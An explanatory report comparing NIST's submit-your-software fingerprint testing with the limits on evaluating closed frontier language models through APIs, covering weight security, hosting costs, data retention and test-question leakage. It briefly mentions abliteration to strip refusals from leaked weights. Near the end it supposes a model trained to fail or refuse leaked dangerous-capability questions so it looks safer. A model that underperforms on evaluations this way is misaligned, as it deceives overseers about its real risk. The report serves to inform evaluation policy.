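# Why government evaluators cannot test closed frontier language models as submitted software

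## How a government referee tests submitted software

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency in the United States Department of Commerce, runs technology evaluations, which are public tests of how well competing products do a job. Makers of fingerprint and face recognition software have entered these tests for more than twenty years. They now send their software to NIST, which runs it on its own computers against images the makers never see. This way of testing is called the submit-your-algorithm protocol.

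The government now also wants to test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model takes in text and computes a continuation piece by piece. Its weights, a very large set of numbers, store what it learned in training, and whoever has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone may download and run these open-weight models. Most frontier models, the most capable of their day, are closed, meaning that only the developer and its chosen hosts, such as cloud companies, hold the weights. Everyone else uses a closed model through an API (application programming interface), a set of rules by which one program sends requests to another. The customer's program sends text over the internet to an endpoint, the network address where the developer's API answers queries under a model's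 name, and gets text back. The model runs on servers that the customer does not control.

Within NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates frontier models. It started under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute (FedScoop, *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*). The Commerce Department replaced the institute with CAISI on 3 June 2025 (ASME, *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*). On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows (Hindustan Times, *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*). By 12 October, reporters were calling the centre CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and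 Standards for Super Intelligence (CNA, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). Its evaluations earlier in 2026, including those of the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, came out under the name CAISI.

The centre works through voluntary agreements with developers, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, giving priority to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. In November 2026, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* that the centre had an allocation of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, that it had no permanent leader, and that it had stopped publishing its research.

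Fingerprint companies submit their software to NIST for testing, but developers of closed frontier models do not submit their models to CAISI in the same way. A current fingerprint test is a good example for seeing what an evaluator loses without the older arrangement, because NIST has written down the test's rules in unusual detail.

### A fingerprint test, step by step

The test is NIST's Friction Ridge Image and Features Technology Evaluation, Exemplar One-to-Many (FRIF TE E1N). Friction ridges are the raised lines on fingers and palms. An exemplar is a print taken on purpose, with ink or a scanner, rather than a mark left at a crime scene. "One-to-many" means that the software takes an unknown person's prints and searches a database for that person, as a police or border system does. NIST sets out the rules in a January 2025 test plan, *Exemplar One-to-Many Friction Ridge Image and Features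 Technology Evaluation*, and in the contract that every developer signs, *Agreement to Participate in Friction Ridge Image and Features Technology Evaluation*.

A developer sends NIST a compiled library, which is machine code that other programs can call, without its source code. The library must contain a fixed set of functions whose names and inputs NIST prescribes. One function turns images into a template, the developer's own compact encoding of a print. Another builds a database of templates, and another searches the database and returns a list of candidates with similarity scores. NIST calls this set of functions an API, but NIST's program and the developer's library run together on the same machine, with no network between them. The developer may include configuration files and trained models in the package, so NIST receives whatever the software has learned.

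Before sending anything, the developer runs a NIST validation script on its own computer. The script links the library to a sample test program and logs the results. The developer then signs and encrypts the output and sends it to NIST. NIST repeats the validation on its own hardware and rejects any submission that produces errors there.

For the real run, NIST links the library to its own test program and runs many copies in parallel on its own servers, with no internet connection. The library may not open network connections or exchange messages with other processes, and it may access no files except its own configuration and the fingerprint database it has built. It must also be stateless, meaning it carries nothing over from one call to the next, and deterministic, meaning it returns the same output for the same input. NIST wants it to be deterministic "on all nodes at all times", where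 a node is one of the servers that share the work.

The images are mostly real ones that police, border officers and other officials collected on duty, and the Privacy Act protects most of the datasets. Developers have no access to them before, during or after the evaluation. They also cannot see what their own library produced from the images unless the NIST official in charge allows it. To prepare, they receive sample prints that, NIST warns in the agreement, resemble the test data "only in format". NIST's plan for a related test, *Proprietary Fingerprint Template III*, is stricter still. A library in that test may return an error message to help its developer find a fault, but NIST will not pass on a message that contains information about an image, and it assumes that any text a human cannot read at a glance does. The precaution makes sense because a library could otherwise encode a fingerprint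 in its error message.

NIST limits the time and memory a library can use. A library should use no more than about 3 GB of memory per process while it extracts features from images, and about 1 GB, on top of the shared database, while it searches. A search may take on average 40 microseconds per person in the database, or 40 seconds for a million people. NIST measures these times on one model of Intel processor and rejects libraries that are too slow. It also forbids nearly all multithreading, which splits one task over several processor cores, partly to keep entrants' timings comparable.

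NIST bans the licence checks, expiry dates and usage counters that are common in commercial software. A submitted library must run on any number of machines, any number of times, without activation or a hardware key, and NIST removes it from the test if it hits a built-in limit.

NIST's reports list the name and checksum of every file it received. A checksum is a short code computed from a file's contents, and a change to the file will almost certainly change the code, so the developer cannot quietly repair anything afterward. NIST gives the example of software that reads its sorting method from a small text file. If NIST finds a defect that the company could fix by changing one setting in that file, the company must still send a new package under a new version number.

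NIST accepts only one submission from each developer every 120 days, and under the NIST agreement the waiting period starts when the previous test ends. NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016) describes a similar interval of four months for face recognition developers. The wait saves server time and makes it harder to tune software to the test. A company that could submit every day might try hundreds of variants and keep whichever scored best, fitting its software to the hidden images without ever seeing one. Developers also cannot easily hide a bad result, because NIST allows no anonymous entries, publishes all results under the developer's name, and lets a developer withdraw without a trace only until the software arrives.

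NIST adopted this arrangement gradually. Its first large one-to-many fingerprint test, the 2003 Fingerprint Vendor Technology Evaluation, required companies to submit hardware as well as software, so a fast search could be due as much to the machine as to the algorithm. From 2003 to 2010, NIST tried software-only testing on the simpler task of comparing two prints. Companies could submit software at any time, and NIST tested it in house and offline, which it recalls as "a novel idea" at the time. For the next one-to-many test, in 2012, NIST accepted only software libraries and ran them on its own ordinary servers. The successor to that test, E1N, takes submissions on demand.

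### The five guarantees

These rules give the referee five guarantees: custody, isolation, secrecy, repeatability and equal conditions.

Custody means that the referee holds the exact copy of the software under test. NIST has the files on its own disks, and published checksums let anyone else who has the files confirm that they are the ones that earned the score. Custody also lets NIST correct its own mistakes. The agreement gives it the right to re-run earlier tests if errors come to light, and it needs nothing from the developer to do so. The ban on licence limits protects this ability, since NIST could not re-run a copy that had expired. But NIST holds machine code and no source, so it can measure what a library does without necessarily learning how. NIST also accepts research prototypes, so the library may not be a product on sale. The score applies only to the submitted files, and a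 police force that buys from the same company still has to find out whether it is getting those files.

Isolation means that the software runs with no connection to its developer or the internet, so it can use only what came in the submitted package. With a connection, it could send a smudged fingerprint to a bigger computer at the company, or to a human examiner, and return the answer as its own.

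Secrecy means that the developer never sees the test items, before, during or after the test. Test data that a referee keeps from all developers is called sequestered data. A company that had the images could tune its software to them or store the right matches, and its score would then reveal little about how well the software matches new prints. Secrecy depends on isolation, since software with a network connection could send the images to the developer. It also requires NIST to keep the templates, because they are made from the images. Because the data stays secret, NIST can test a new entrant on the same prints years later and compare the two scores.

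Repeatability means that the same input gives the same output every time the referee runs the test. Having the software in its possession does not guarantee this, because the same program can answer differently on Tuesday if it draws random numbers or remembers Monday's searches. NIST therefore requires the software to be deterministic and stateless. If a repeated run gives a different result, NIST knows that something has gone wrong in either the library or its own test program, and can look for the fault.

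To keep conditions equal, NIST runs every program on the same processor with the same limits on time and memory. More computation often makes a program more accurate. A program that has ten minutes for each search can make comparisons that a program with one minute has to skip. Because the conditions are the same, differences in the ranking mostly reflect differences between the algorithms.

Custody matters more than the other four because it lets the referee check or impose them without asking the developer. NIST can run the same search twice to check whether a library is deterministic, instead of taking the developer's word for it. It can also unplug the server, because it owns it. If the developer had kept the software, the contract could have included the same rules, but NIST would have had to trust the developer to follow them.

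### When participants run the test themselves

NIST has long run tests this way. In its Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which began in 1992 to support research on search engines, participants traditionally receive a collection of documents and a list of search topics. They run their own systems on their own computers and send back a ranked list of documents for each topic. NIST's assessors then pool the documents near the top of the lists and judge which are relevant. Participants can't copy the answers, because the judgements are made after the lists are in, but otherwise NIST relies on them to follow the rules. A team could adjust its system after reading the topics, or have a person edit the lists and declare the result automatic, and NIST would have only the lists to check. It has no copy of the system to run again, and participants' hardware may range from a doctoral student's desktop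 to a company's thousand servers. These limits are acceptable at a research meeting, where people come to compare methods and have little to gain by cheating, and the arrangement makes the test easy to enter. An evaluator who queries a closed language model through its endpoint is in much the same position as TREC's organisers, because the developer runs the model and returns only its outputs.

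## Why frontier models are not sent to the referee's computers

CAISI would be in a better position than TREC's organisers if developers sent it their weights, as fingerprint companies send NIST their libraries. People usually give secrecy and scale as the reasons developers don't. Secrecy is a serious reason, because the weights are too valuable, and in the wrong hands too dangerous, to let out, although developers have made exceptions. The claim that frontier models are too large for any government agency to run explains much less, as some simple arithmetic shows.

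### What a developer risks

A developer that sells access through an API can cut a customer off by cancelling the customer's key, but it has no such control over a copy of the weights. Weights are files, and anyone who has them can copy them perfectly, run them on rented machines and pass them on. If a copy leaks, the developer can ask websites to take it down, but it can't delete the copies that people have already saved.

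Models have leaked after companies deliberately shared copies with outsiders. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access, and about a week later someone posted them on the message board 4chan. In January 2024, an employee of an early customer of Mistral, a French AI company, put a compressed copy of an unreleased Mistral model online. In both cases the leak seems to have come from someone the developer had trusted with a copy, and sending a model to a government tester would mean trusting another outsider.

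Theft would harm the developer commercially, because it has paid for the data, computing and staff used in training, and the thief gets the result for nothing. A rival could sell access to the stolen model at a lower price, since it has no training costs to recover, or train the model further for its own purposes. A 2024 notice in the Federal Register described how open models allow developers and others to adapt them with "widely available computing", and anyone could do the same with a leaked closed model.

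The security harm depends on what the model can do and which safeguards are included in its files. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and many also screen requests and answers with separate programs, called classifiers, that run on the developer's servers. A thief who copies the weights gets the trained refusals but not the classifiers, and the refusals can be removed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which tested an open-weight model from a Beijing company, warns that users who host such a model themselves can get around its safeguards. One method is abliteration, which removes a model's tendency to refuse.

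The same assessment indicates how much an attacker could gain from leaked weights. In ExploitBench, one of CAISI's tests, a model must turn known flaws in the code that runs JavaScript in Chrome into working attacks. GLM-5.2, which CAISI thought probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model when it came out, scored 21.4% of the available points. Anthropic's closed model Mythos Preview scored 57.2%. If Mythos Preview's weights had leaked that month, attackers would have had a model that scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2, which they could already download.

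Fingerprint companies accept a small version of this risk. Their packages may contain trained models, and because NIST bans licence checks, a stolen copy would run on anyone's machine indefinitely. But a stolen fingerprint library can only match fingerprints, and a thief would struggle to adapt it to anything else without the source code, whereas a language model can be quickly retrained for a new purpose with standard tools. The companies also benefit from being tested, because police forces and border agencies can read NIST's published results before they buy. Developers of frontier models have less to gain, since they already sell to millions of customers who have never looked at a government test score.

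### What developers have promised, and what RAND advises

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to invest in cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders to protect unreleased model weights, and to have outside experts test their systems before release. They presumably saw no conflict between the two promises because outside experts can test a model through an API.

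When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had put more than 100 security controls in place, including a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. It also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Because the weights are so large, this limit slows a theft enough to give the security team time to notice. At an assumed 10 megabits per second, moving a one-terabyte file out would take more than nine days. Anthropic designed these measures mainly against criminal groups and similar attackers, and did not claim they would stop a state that specifically targeted the company.

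*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, is the most thorough public study of the problem. It lists 38 ways an attacker could get at weights, from bribing an employee to tampering with hardware before delivery. It also defines five security levels, the lowest of which keeps out amateurs and the highest of which withstands top-priority operations by the most capable states. The researchers judged that no developer could reach the highest level at the time, and that getting there would probably take help from national security agencies. One of their first recommendations is that developers keep all copies of their weights on a small number of closely monitored systems and reduce the number of people with access.

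This advice counts against sending a copy to every agency that wants to run a test, but it doesn't show that a government computer must be an insecure place to keep one. A laboratory that guards nuclear secrets may well be harder to steal from than a technology company, as RAND's view of the highest security level suggests. Developers already place copies of closed weights outside their own buildings, with the cloud companies that sell access to their models, under contracts and technical controls. A developer that refuses to give NIST a copy is judging NIST's security and what the developer would get in return, and it can judge another site differently.

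### How much memory and time a test takes

Each number in a model's weights is a parameter. To answer at a useful speed, the model needs all its parameters in the memory of accelerators, the specialised chips, mostly GPUs, that do the arithmetic. The memory it needs is:

memory = (number of parameters × bytes per parameter) + working memory

Developers often release weights with two bytes for each parameter. Rounding each number to one byte halves the memory and usually costs little accuracy.

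Mistral Large 4, an open-weight model, has 1.05 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up about 1,050 gigabytes (GB). An NVIDIA H200 accelerator, one of the types that CAISI uses, has 141 GB of memory, so the weights need eight accelerators. Manufacturers commonly sell these in servers of eight, so one server can hold a trillion-parameter model. At two bytes per parameter, the weights would need fifteen accelerators, or two servers.

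Eight accelerators have 1,128 GB between them, which leaves only 78 GB for working memory. A model processes text in tokens, pieces that average a little less than a word, and it stores some intermediate results for every token in a conversation to avoid recomputing them. The amount varies widely with the model's design. If it is 100 kilobytes per token, a conversation of 200,000 tokens takes 20 GB, and a single server has room for only three at a time. Adding a second server, with another 1,128 GB, would make room for about sixty. Two servers are a realistic minimum for serious testing of a model this size.

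A test takes longer the more the model writes. In an agent test, the model gets tools, such as a command line, and works on a task over many turns. CTF-Archive, which CAISI used on GLM-5.2, has 285 hacking challenges of this kind. CAISI capped each challenge at one million weighted tokens. Each token the model writes counts in full, and each new token it reads counts as 23% of a token. Every input token, including text the model has already seen, adds another 2% on every turn.

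| Quantity | Figure | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges | 285 | CAISI |
| Cap per challenge | 1,000,000 weighted tokens | CAISI |
| Turns per challenge | 400 | assumed |
| Tokens the model writes per challenge | 150,000 | assumed |
| Tokens that come back from tools per challenge | 50,000 | assumed |
| Conversations running at once | 40 | assumed |
| Writing speed in each conversation | 25 tokens per second | assumed |

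A challenge with these figures counts as about 960,000 tokens, nearly the whole cap. The model's own writing accounts for 150,000 and the tool output for 11,500. The conversation grows from nothing to 200,000 tokens, so it averages 100,000 over 400 turns. That makes 40 million tokens of input, which count at 2%, or 800,000. At 25 tokens per second, the model needs 100 minutes to write its 150,000 tokens. Forty conversations at once produce 1,000 tokens per second, and the whole benchmark requires 285 × 150,000, or about 43 million tokens. The two servers would finish it in about twelve hours, plus the time the tools take to run.

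In the worst case, if the model used the entire cap for writing, the benchmark would take 285 million tokens and a little over three days. CAISI's other large agent test, SWE-Bench Verified, has 489 programming problems with half the cap for each, which would add nearly three days on the same assumption. Running both tests would take two servers about six days.

At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour per accelerator, sixteen accelerators would cost $48 an hour, or about $7,000 for the six days. Renting both servers for a year would cost about $420,000.

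### What CAISI can afford

CAISI could pay that out of its $10 million a year. That figure is a ceiling. Federal Budget IQ, which reports on federal spending, quotes Congress's explanatory statement for the fiscal year 2026 spending agreement as setting aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI research and "up to $10,000,000" for work through CAISI. In April 2026, members of the House of Representatives gave the same amount in their *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), which asked the leaders of the appropriations committee to fund NIST's AI work fully in the next budget.

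A shortage of hardware can't be the reason that CAISI doesn't host a model with a trillion parameters, because two servers all year would take about 4% of $10 million. The rest has to pay for staff, specialists in cybersecurity and biology, and access to other models, so the centre is not rich. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI has asked policymakers to give it more money.

Closed models might be larger. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the number of parameters in their frontier models, so outsiders cannot calculate how much hardware they need. If one were ten times the size of Mistral Large 4, its weights would take up 10.5 TB at one byte per parameter and fill 75 accelerators. Allowing about as much again for working memory makes 160 accelerators, or twenty servers. At the same assumed price, these would cost about $4.2 million a year, far too much for CAISI to keep them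 running all the time. A month of testing would cost about $350,000, which is a lot for a small agency, but CAISI could manage one or two such tests a year.

Other parts of the government have far bigger machines. Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), has 2,560 NVIDIA Grace Hopper chips. Assuming 96 GB of accelerator memory per chip, it has about 246 TB in total, and a 10.5 TB model would take up about 4% of that. In July 2026, the NNSA (2026), which looks after US nuclear weapons, announced two more supercomputers for Los Alamos, Mission and Vision, which will use NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin platform.

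An agency could therefore host a frontier model of about a trillion parameters, and probably one ten times as large. Developers need enormous numbers of chips to serve their customers, which may be why people imagine that a single tester would need a data centre, but a tester needs only one working copy. Hosting a model would still be difficult, because running it correctly takes more than memory. A developer may have written its own software for spreading the model over many chips, and Google runs its Gemini models on chips of its own design. An agency that received only the weights would have to rebuild much of this, or receive the software too.

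The two usual reasons, the model's size and the risk of a leak, also weaken each other. If a model were too large for a government agency to run, most thieves couldn't run it either, and a leak would be less of a worry. Because models cost little to run, the argument from size is weak and the weights are worth guarding.

### NIST looks for a host

NIST's purchasing documents treat hosting as a service that it can buy. NIST's *AI Model Hosting and Inference* (2026), published on 24 February 2026, is a "sources sought" notice, which an agency uses to ask companies what they could supply before it decides whether to buy. According to the notice, CAISI needs hosting for open-weight models because President Trump's AI Action Plan requires it to evaluate frontier systems for national security risks. NIST wanted a company that could put a new model online within a few business days of its release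 and add capacity quickly without advance reservations, at normal industry prices. The company would also need a checklist for confirming that it was running each model correctly, and it could not retain the data that passed through the service. A provider that kept CAISI's test questions and sent them to a developer would make them useless for testing.

NIST revised the notice on 10 March to add requirements for CAISI's access to the models. CAISI now wanted to send a model raw text without the chat template, the standard formatting around a user's message. It also wanted direct access to the GPUs so that it could run any program on them. With the weights and this access, an evaluator can retrain a model or record its internal activity, which a customer of an ordinary API cannot do. The host had to keep all data and processing inside the United States and follow the federal security rules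 for sensitive but unclassified information. Those rules suit a service that holds test questions alongside weights that anyone can download, but a developer that wanted protection against foreign intelligence services would ask for far more.

According to NIST's listing, the notice closed on 16 March. NIST expected to request price quotations by the end of that month and award a contract by the end of June. It is unclear whether it did, but by early July CAISI was running a large open-weight model on cloud servers that it described as its own.

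### An open-weight model on CAISI's servers

The model was GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. CAISI dated its assessment 8 July, 22 days later. It downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and ran them on H200, B200 and B300 accelerators. It deliberately avoided the APIs of Z.ai and other companies that offer the model, and warned that tests through them might give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

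This is close to the submit-your-algorithm protocol, except that Z.ai didn't have to submit the model. CAISI held the files, chose the settings and could rerun the model later whatever Z.ai did. It also didn't have to show Z.ai any test questions, which matters for PortBench, an unpublished test that CAISI wrote. In PortBench, a model rewrites a command-line program in a different programming language. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. Overall, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025.

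Even with the weights, CAISI had to decide how to run the model. Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 at two bytes per parameter, but CAISI ran it at one byte because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to users. To check that neither the rounding nor a setup mistake had weakened the model, CAISI repeated two of Z.ai's published tests and got the same results. It also used a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, without which scores fell by 5–10%. NIST does not face these choices when it tests fingerprint software, because the company sends its configuration files along with its library. CAISI had to work out the configuration from Z.ai's public documentation, and it published no checksum for the files it tested.

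The same assessment compares GLM-5.2 with closed American models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which CAISI instead queried through cloud-based API services. For the capability tests, it used versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the system-level safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not lower the scores. The public can't get those versions, so the developers, or hosts acting for them, must have provided them. For the safeguard tests, CAISI used the versions that ordinary customers get.

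On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7, Opus 4.8 scored 60.7, GPT-5.5 scored 78.0 and Mythos Preview scored 80.1. CAISI gave every model the same token budget, which keeps conditions equal up to a point. But it knows which files and chips produced GLM-5.2's score, while for the other three it relies on what the developers say. GLM-5.2 trails by enough that this probably doesn't change its rank. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview are only 2.1 points apart, less than the margin of error CAISI gives for either score, so it's unclear from this test which is better. CAISI also could not repeat the comparison once a developer withdrew its model.

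### Closed models inside government sites

Developers have let closed models into government buildings, so secrecy isn't an absolute bar. The clearest case is at Los Alamos National Laboratory. In January 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) announced that the company would work with Microsoft to deploy o1 or a related model on the Venado supercomputer, for researchers at Los Alamos and two other nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. Los Alamos said that the partners would "install" the models on the machine, which it planned to move to a classified network. By the end of August, Venado was on that network and running o3, a more advanced model. After visiting the laboratory, Vox reported that the model was on supercomputers used to process data from nuclear weapons tests.

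Here a closed model ran on a government computer that was cut off from the public internet. But OpenAI kept a say in how the laboratories used it. For work on nuclear security, it promised "careful and selective review of use cases" and consultations with OpenAI researchers who hold security clearances. Neither OpenAI in its January announcement nor the laboratory in August explained who could open the weight files, or whether laboratory staff could examine, copy or retrain the model. Staff could run the machine without having access to the weights, because hardware can be set up to keep them encrypted even from its operators.

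There is also no sign that the laboratories installed o3 to test it. Their stated purpose was research on subjects such as how plutonium ages. One of the listed subjects, "ensuring effective guardrails against biological threats", might involve some testing of AI models, but the laboratory did not say so. In July 2024, more than six months before the agreement about Venado, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) announced a separate study with OpenAI to evaluate the biological risks of AI models. OpenAI said it would work with the laboratory's biologists to assess how far advanced models could help someone make a biological weapon.

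OpenAI's later agreement with the Pentagon shows how a model can enter a classified network while its developer keeps control. *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't* (Outlook Business, 2026) reports that the terms limit the deployment to the cloud, give OpenAI "full discretion" over its safety stack (the classifiers and other controls around the model), and keep its own cleared staff involved. OpenAI also said it would not supply versions with the guardrails off. These terms are reasonable for a supplier worried about misuse, but a referee could hardly accept them, because the company under test would be running and updating part of the system during the test.

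The Pentagon has also discussed going further by letting companies such as OpenAI and xAI train military versions of their models in accredited data centres, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which draws on a report in MIT Technology Review. A copy of the model would be kept alongside classified data. The Pentagon would own the data, and company staff would get access only in rare cases and with a clearance. If the plan goes ahead, developers will have accepted that a copy of their weights can stay in a government-approved facility that their employees can seldom enter.

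Secure space for such copies is also growing. Constantin (2026), in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*, reported that the two companies will run CoreWeave's commercial AI cloud inside data centres accredited for highly classified intelligence work. But CAISI leads unclassified evaluations, and developers have been willing to put closed weights mostly in classified facilities. There the government is also a paying customer or a research partner, which gives the developer a reason to take the risk. CAISI offers no comparable business, and its agreements with developers are voluntary.

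## What happens to secret test questions sent through an API

CAISI kept its PortBench tasks from Z.ai by running GLM-5.2 itself, but to test the closed American models it had to send the same tasks to outside cloud services. An evaluator testing a closed model can keep the questions secret only until the test begins, because the host's servers have to process every question. After that, secrecy depends on what the companies do with their copy.

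### One question's route to the developer

When an evaluator asks a closed model a secret chemistry question, a test program on the evaluator's computer builds a request containing the question, instructions for formatting the answer, and an API key, which identifies the customer. The correct answer stays on that computer because the program needs it only to score the reply.

The program encrypts the request before sending it, so the internet companies that carry it can't read it. The developer's server decrypts it because the model computes on unencrypted text. From then on, the developer has the question in readable form, attached to a customer account. If the account belongs to a government evaluator, the developer can also guess that the question comes from a test.

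The server splits the question into tokens and passes them to the accelerators that run the model. Classifiers may check the question, the reply or both for misuse. Some services keep the processed opening of a prompt for a while, so that the next request with the same opening takes less computation. The server may log the question, the reply and the classifiers' results.

These classifiers screen for questions about chemical weapons, biology and hacking, which are also CAISI's priorities. An employee who reviews suspected abuse is therefore more likely to see a secret question about a nerve agent than one about algebra.

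Agent tests reveal more to the developer than single questions do. The evaluator's machine runs the tools, but the model needs to see the files and command output they return, so the developer receives these too. In many hacking challenges, the model succeeds by finding a hidden string of characters called a flag. If it reports the flag, the developer's log contains the challenge, a worked solution and the answer. After a single question, the log contains the question and the model's reply, which may be wrong, though the developer could pay an expert such as a chemist to supply the right answer.

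### How long developers keep it

By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API prompts and replies for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Its documentation, as quoted by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, allows longer storage if the law requires it or if it is "reasonably necessary to protect our services or any third party from harm". A US court required longer storage in May 2025, when it ordered OpenAI to preserve model output it would otherwise have deleted, as part of the New York Times's copyright case. The order covered API customers without a zero-retention agreement and stayed in force until late September.

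OpenAI offers stricter terms to customers it approves. Under Modified Abuse Monitoring, it leaves customers' content out of its abuse logs, except for images and files "in rare cases". Zero Data Retention does the same and also switches off a setting that stores replies for later use. Some endpoints and features may still store data, so an evaluator has to check each feature the test program uses. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises that the company does not retain Zero Data Retention customers' prompts or replies after processing a request. It also says that OpenAI does not train on enterprise customers' data "unless customers explicitly opt-in".

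Anthropic also offers zero retention, with gaps. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the arrangement covers its main API for sending messages to Claude, but not Workbench, the web page where customers try out prompts. If an evaluator pasted a secret question into Workbench to check its wording, the arrangement would not cover that question. In an earlier version of its terms, Anthropic kept the results of its safety classifiers even under zero retention, and warned that uploading files or sending requests in batches could override the arrangement.

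The largest exception concerns Anthropic's strongest models. Anthropic requires business customers to accept 30 days of data retention to use Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' August article *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic tells customers with zero retention that they must turn retention on to use such models, even if they reach Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. It describes this as "limited data retention and review" for its safety work. In a passage quoted in the online discussion *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, the company promises not to train new Claude models on the data, to log all human access to it, and to delete it after 30 days "in almost all cases".

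Developers want these logs partly to catch attacks split into many harmless-looking requests, which a classifier that sees one request at a time will miss. On 19 August 2026, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for misuse across related requests and sends the company only a narrow safety signal. OpenAI was still testing it with early customers. If the system works, an evaluator could test the newest models without leaving a month's worth of questions on the developer's servers, although the developer would still learn something about the requests that triggered a signal.

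Sending questions through a cloud company adds another set of terms. Anthropic says that on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud the cloud provider is the data processor, and refers customers to that provider's rules. CAISI used cloud services for its closed-model tests, so it would have had to check the cloud company's terms as well as the developer's. It may have negotiated better terms than ordinary customers get.

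Developers probably rarely break these promises deliberately. Banks, hospitals and rival software companies send valuable secrets through the same APIs, and a developer caught training on them would lose far more than it could gain from a better test score. But an evaluator can't inspect the developer's disks to confirm a deletion, and would struggle to trace a leak back to one log.

### How leaked questions change a score

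The simplest way to spoil a test is to train a model on its questions. This can happen by accident, for example if one team saves conversations for research and another team later collects them as training data. The model may then remember an answer it could not have worked out.

Close variants of test questions are harder to detect than copies. An employee who has read twenty questions from a test can commission two thousand similar ones for the model to train on instead of the originals. A search of the training data for the test's exact wording would then find nothing. Some of the improvement in the score may be real, since training on chemistry questions can improve a model's ability in chemistry, but the score is misleading to the extent that the model learned the style of this one test.

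Repeated testing on the same questions can produce misleadingly high scores even if nobody reads the questions. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model, each of which would get 50% of an endless supply of questions right, and tests them all on the same 120 questions. Chance alone would give the scores a standard deviation of about 4.6 percentage points. If the versions' errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 58.5% on average, and the developer would release that one. Versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller. NIST's 120-day wait between fingerprint submissions limits this kind of selection, but a developer that kept a copy of the questions could rerun the test in house every day.

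A simple formula gives the effect of a leak. Let *a* be the model's true accuracy on questions it has not seen, and *c* the share of the test that has leaked. Assume that the model answers every leaked question correctly and that the leaked questions are no harder or easier than the rest. Then:

score = a(1 − c) + c

A model with a true accuracy of 50% gets half of the unleaked questions right. If 10% of the questions have leaked and it gets all of those right, it scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.1, or 55%.

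| True accuracy | 5% leaked | 10% leaked | 25% leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24% | 28% | 40% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 55% | 62.5% |
| 80% | 81% | 82% | 85% |

A leak raises a model's score by c(1 − a), where c is the share of questions leaked and a is the model's true accuracy, so it helps weak models most. Leaks are especially troublesome in a ranking, because a model with a true accuracy of 50% and a 10% leak would score 55% and pass a model with no leak that scores 53%. Leaks are also easy to miss. On a test of 120 questions, a score near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 9 points either way, which is larger than the 5-point gain.

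An evaluator who knew *c* could calculate the true accuracy as *a* = (score − *c*)/(1 − *c*). Usually the evaluator knows only the score, and the methods for detecting contamination through queries are too weak to estimate *c* with any precision.

Perfect recall is the worst case. If the model got only 80% of the leaked questions right, its score in the example would be 53% instead of 55%. In a test of dangerous abilities, a developer might prefer a low score. A model that had learned to fail or refuse every leaked question would score a(1 − c), or 45% in the example, and would look less dangerous than it was.

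### ARC Prize's separate sets

ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation, handles the problem by keeping different questions for different kinds of entrant. In its best-known puzzles, the solver sees a few pairs of small coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies that rule to a new grid. For ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, the foundation published 1,000 training puzzles and made three evaluation sets of 120 puzzles each.

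One of the three puzzle sets is public. ARC Prize uses the semi-private set to test commercial models through their APIs, and accepts some risk that the puzzles will leak from the companies' servers. It reserves the fully private set for a contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts data science competitions. Contestants upload their programs, and Kaggle runs them on its own machines without internet access.

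The contest closely resembles the submit-your-algorithm protocol, and it excludes models that are available only through an API. Submitted programs have no internet access, so they cannot call OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, and neither company is going to upload its weights to Kaggle. The strongest models are therefore never tested on the best-protected puzzles. ARC Prize tried to make its evaluation sets equally hard, so comparing a model's scores on the two hidden sets would be a good check for leaks, but it can run these models only on the semi-private set.

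The winning entry in the 2025 contest solved about 24% of the private puzzles. That November, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 solved about 38% of the semi-private ones. Kaggle strictly limits the computing power contestants can use, and Opus 4.5 is a much bigger model than any of them could run, so the gap is not evidence of a leak.

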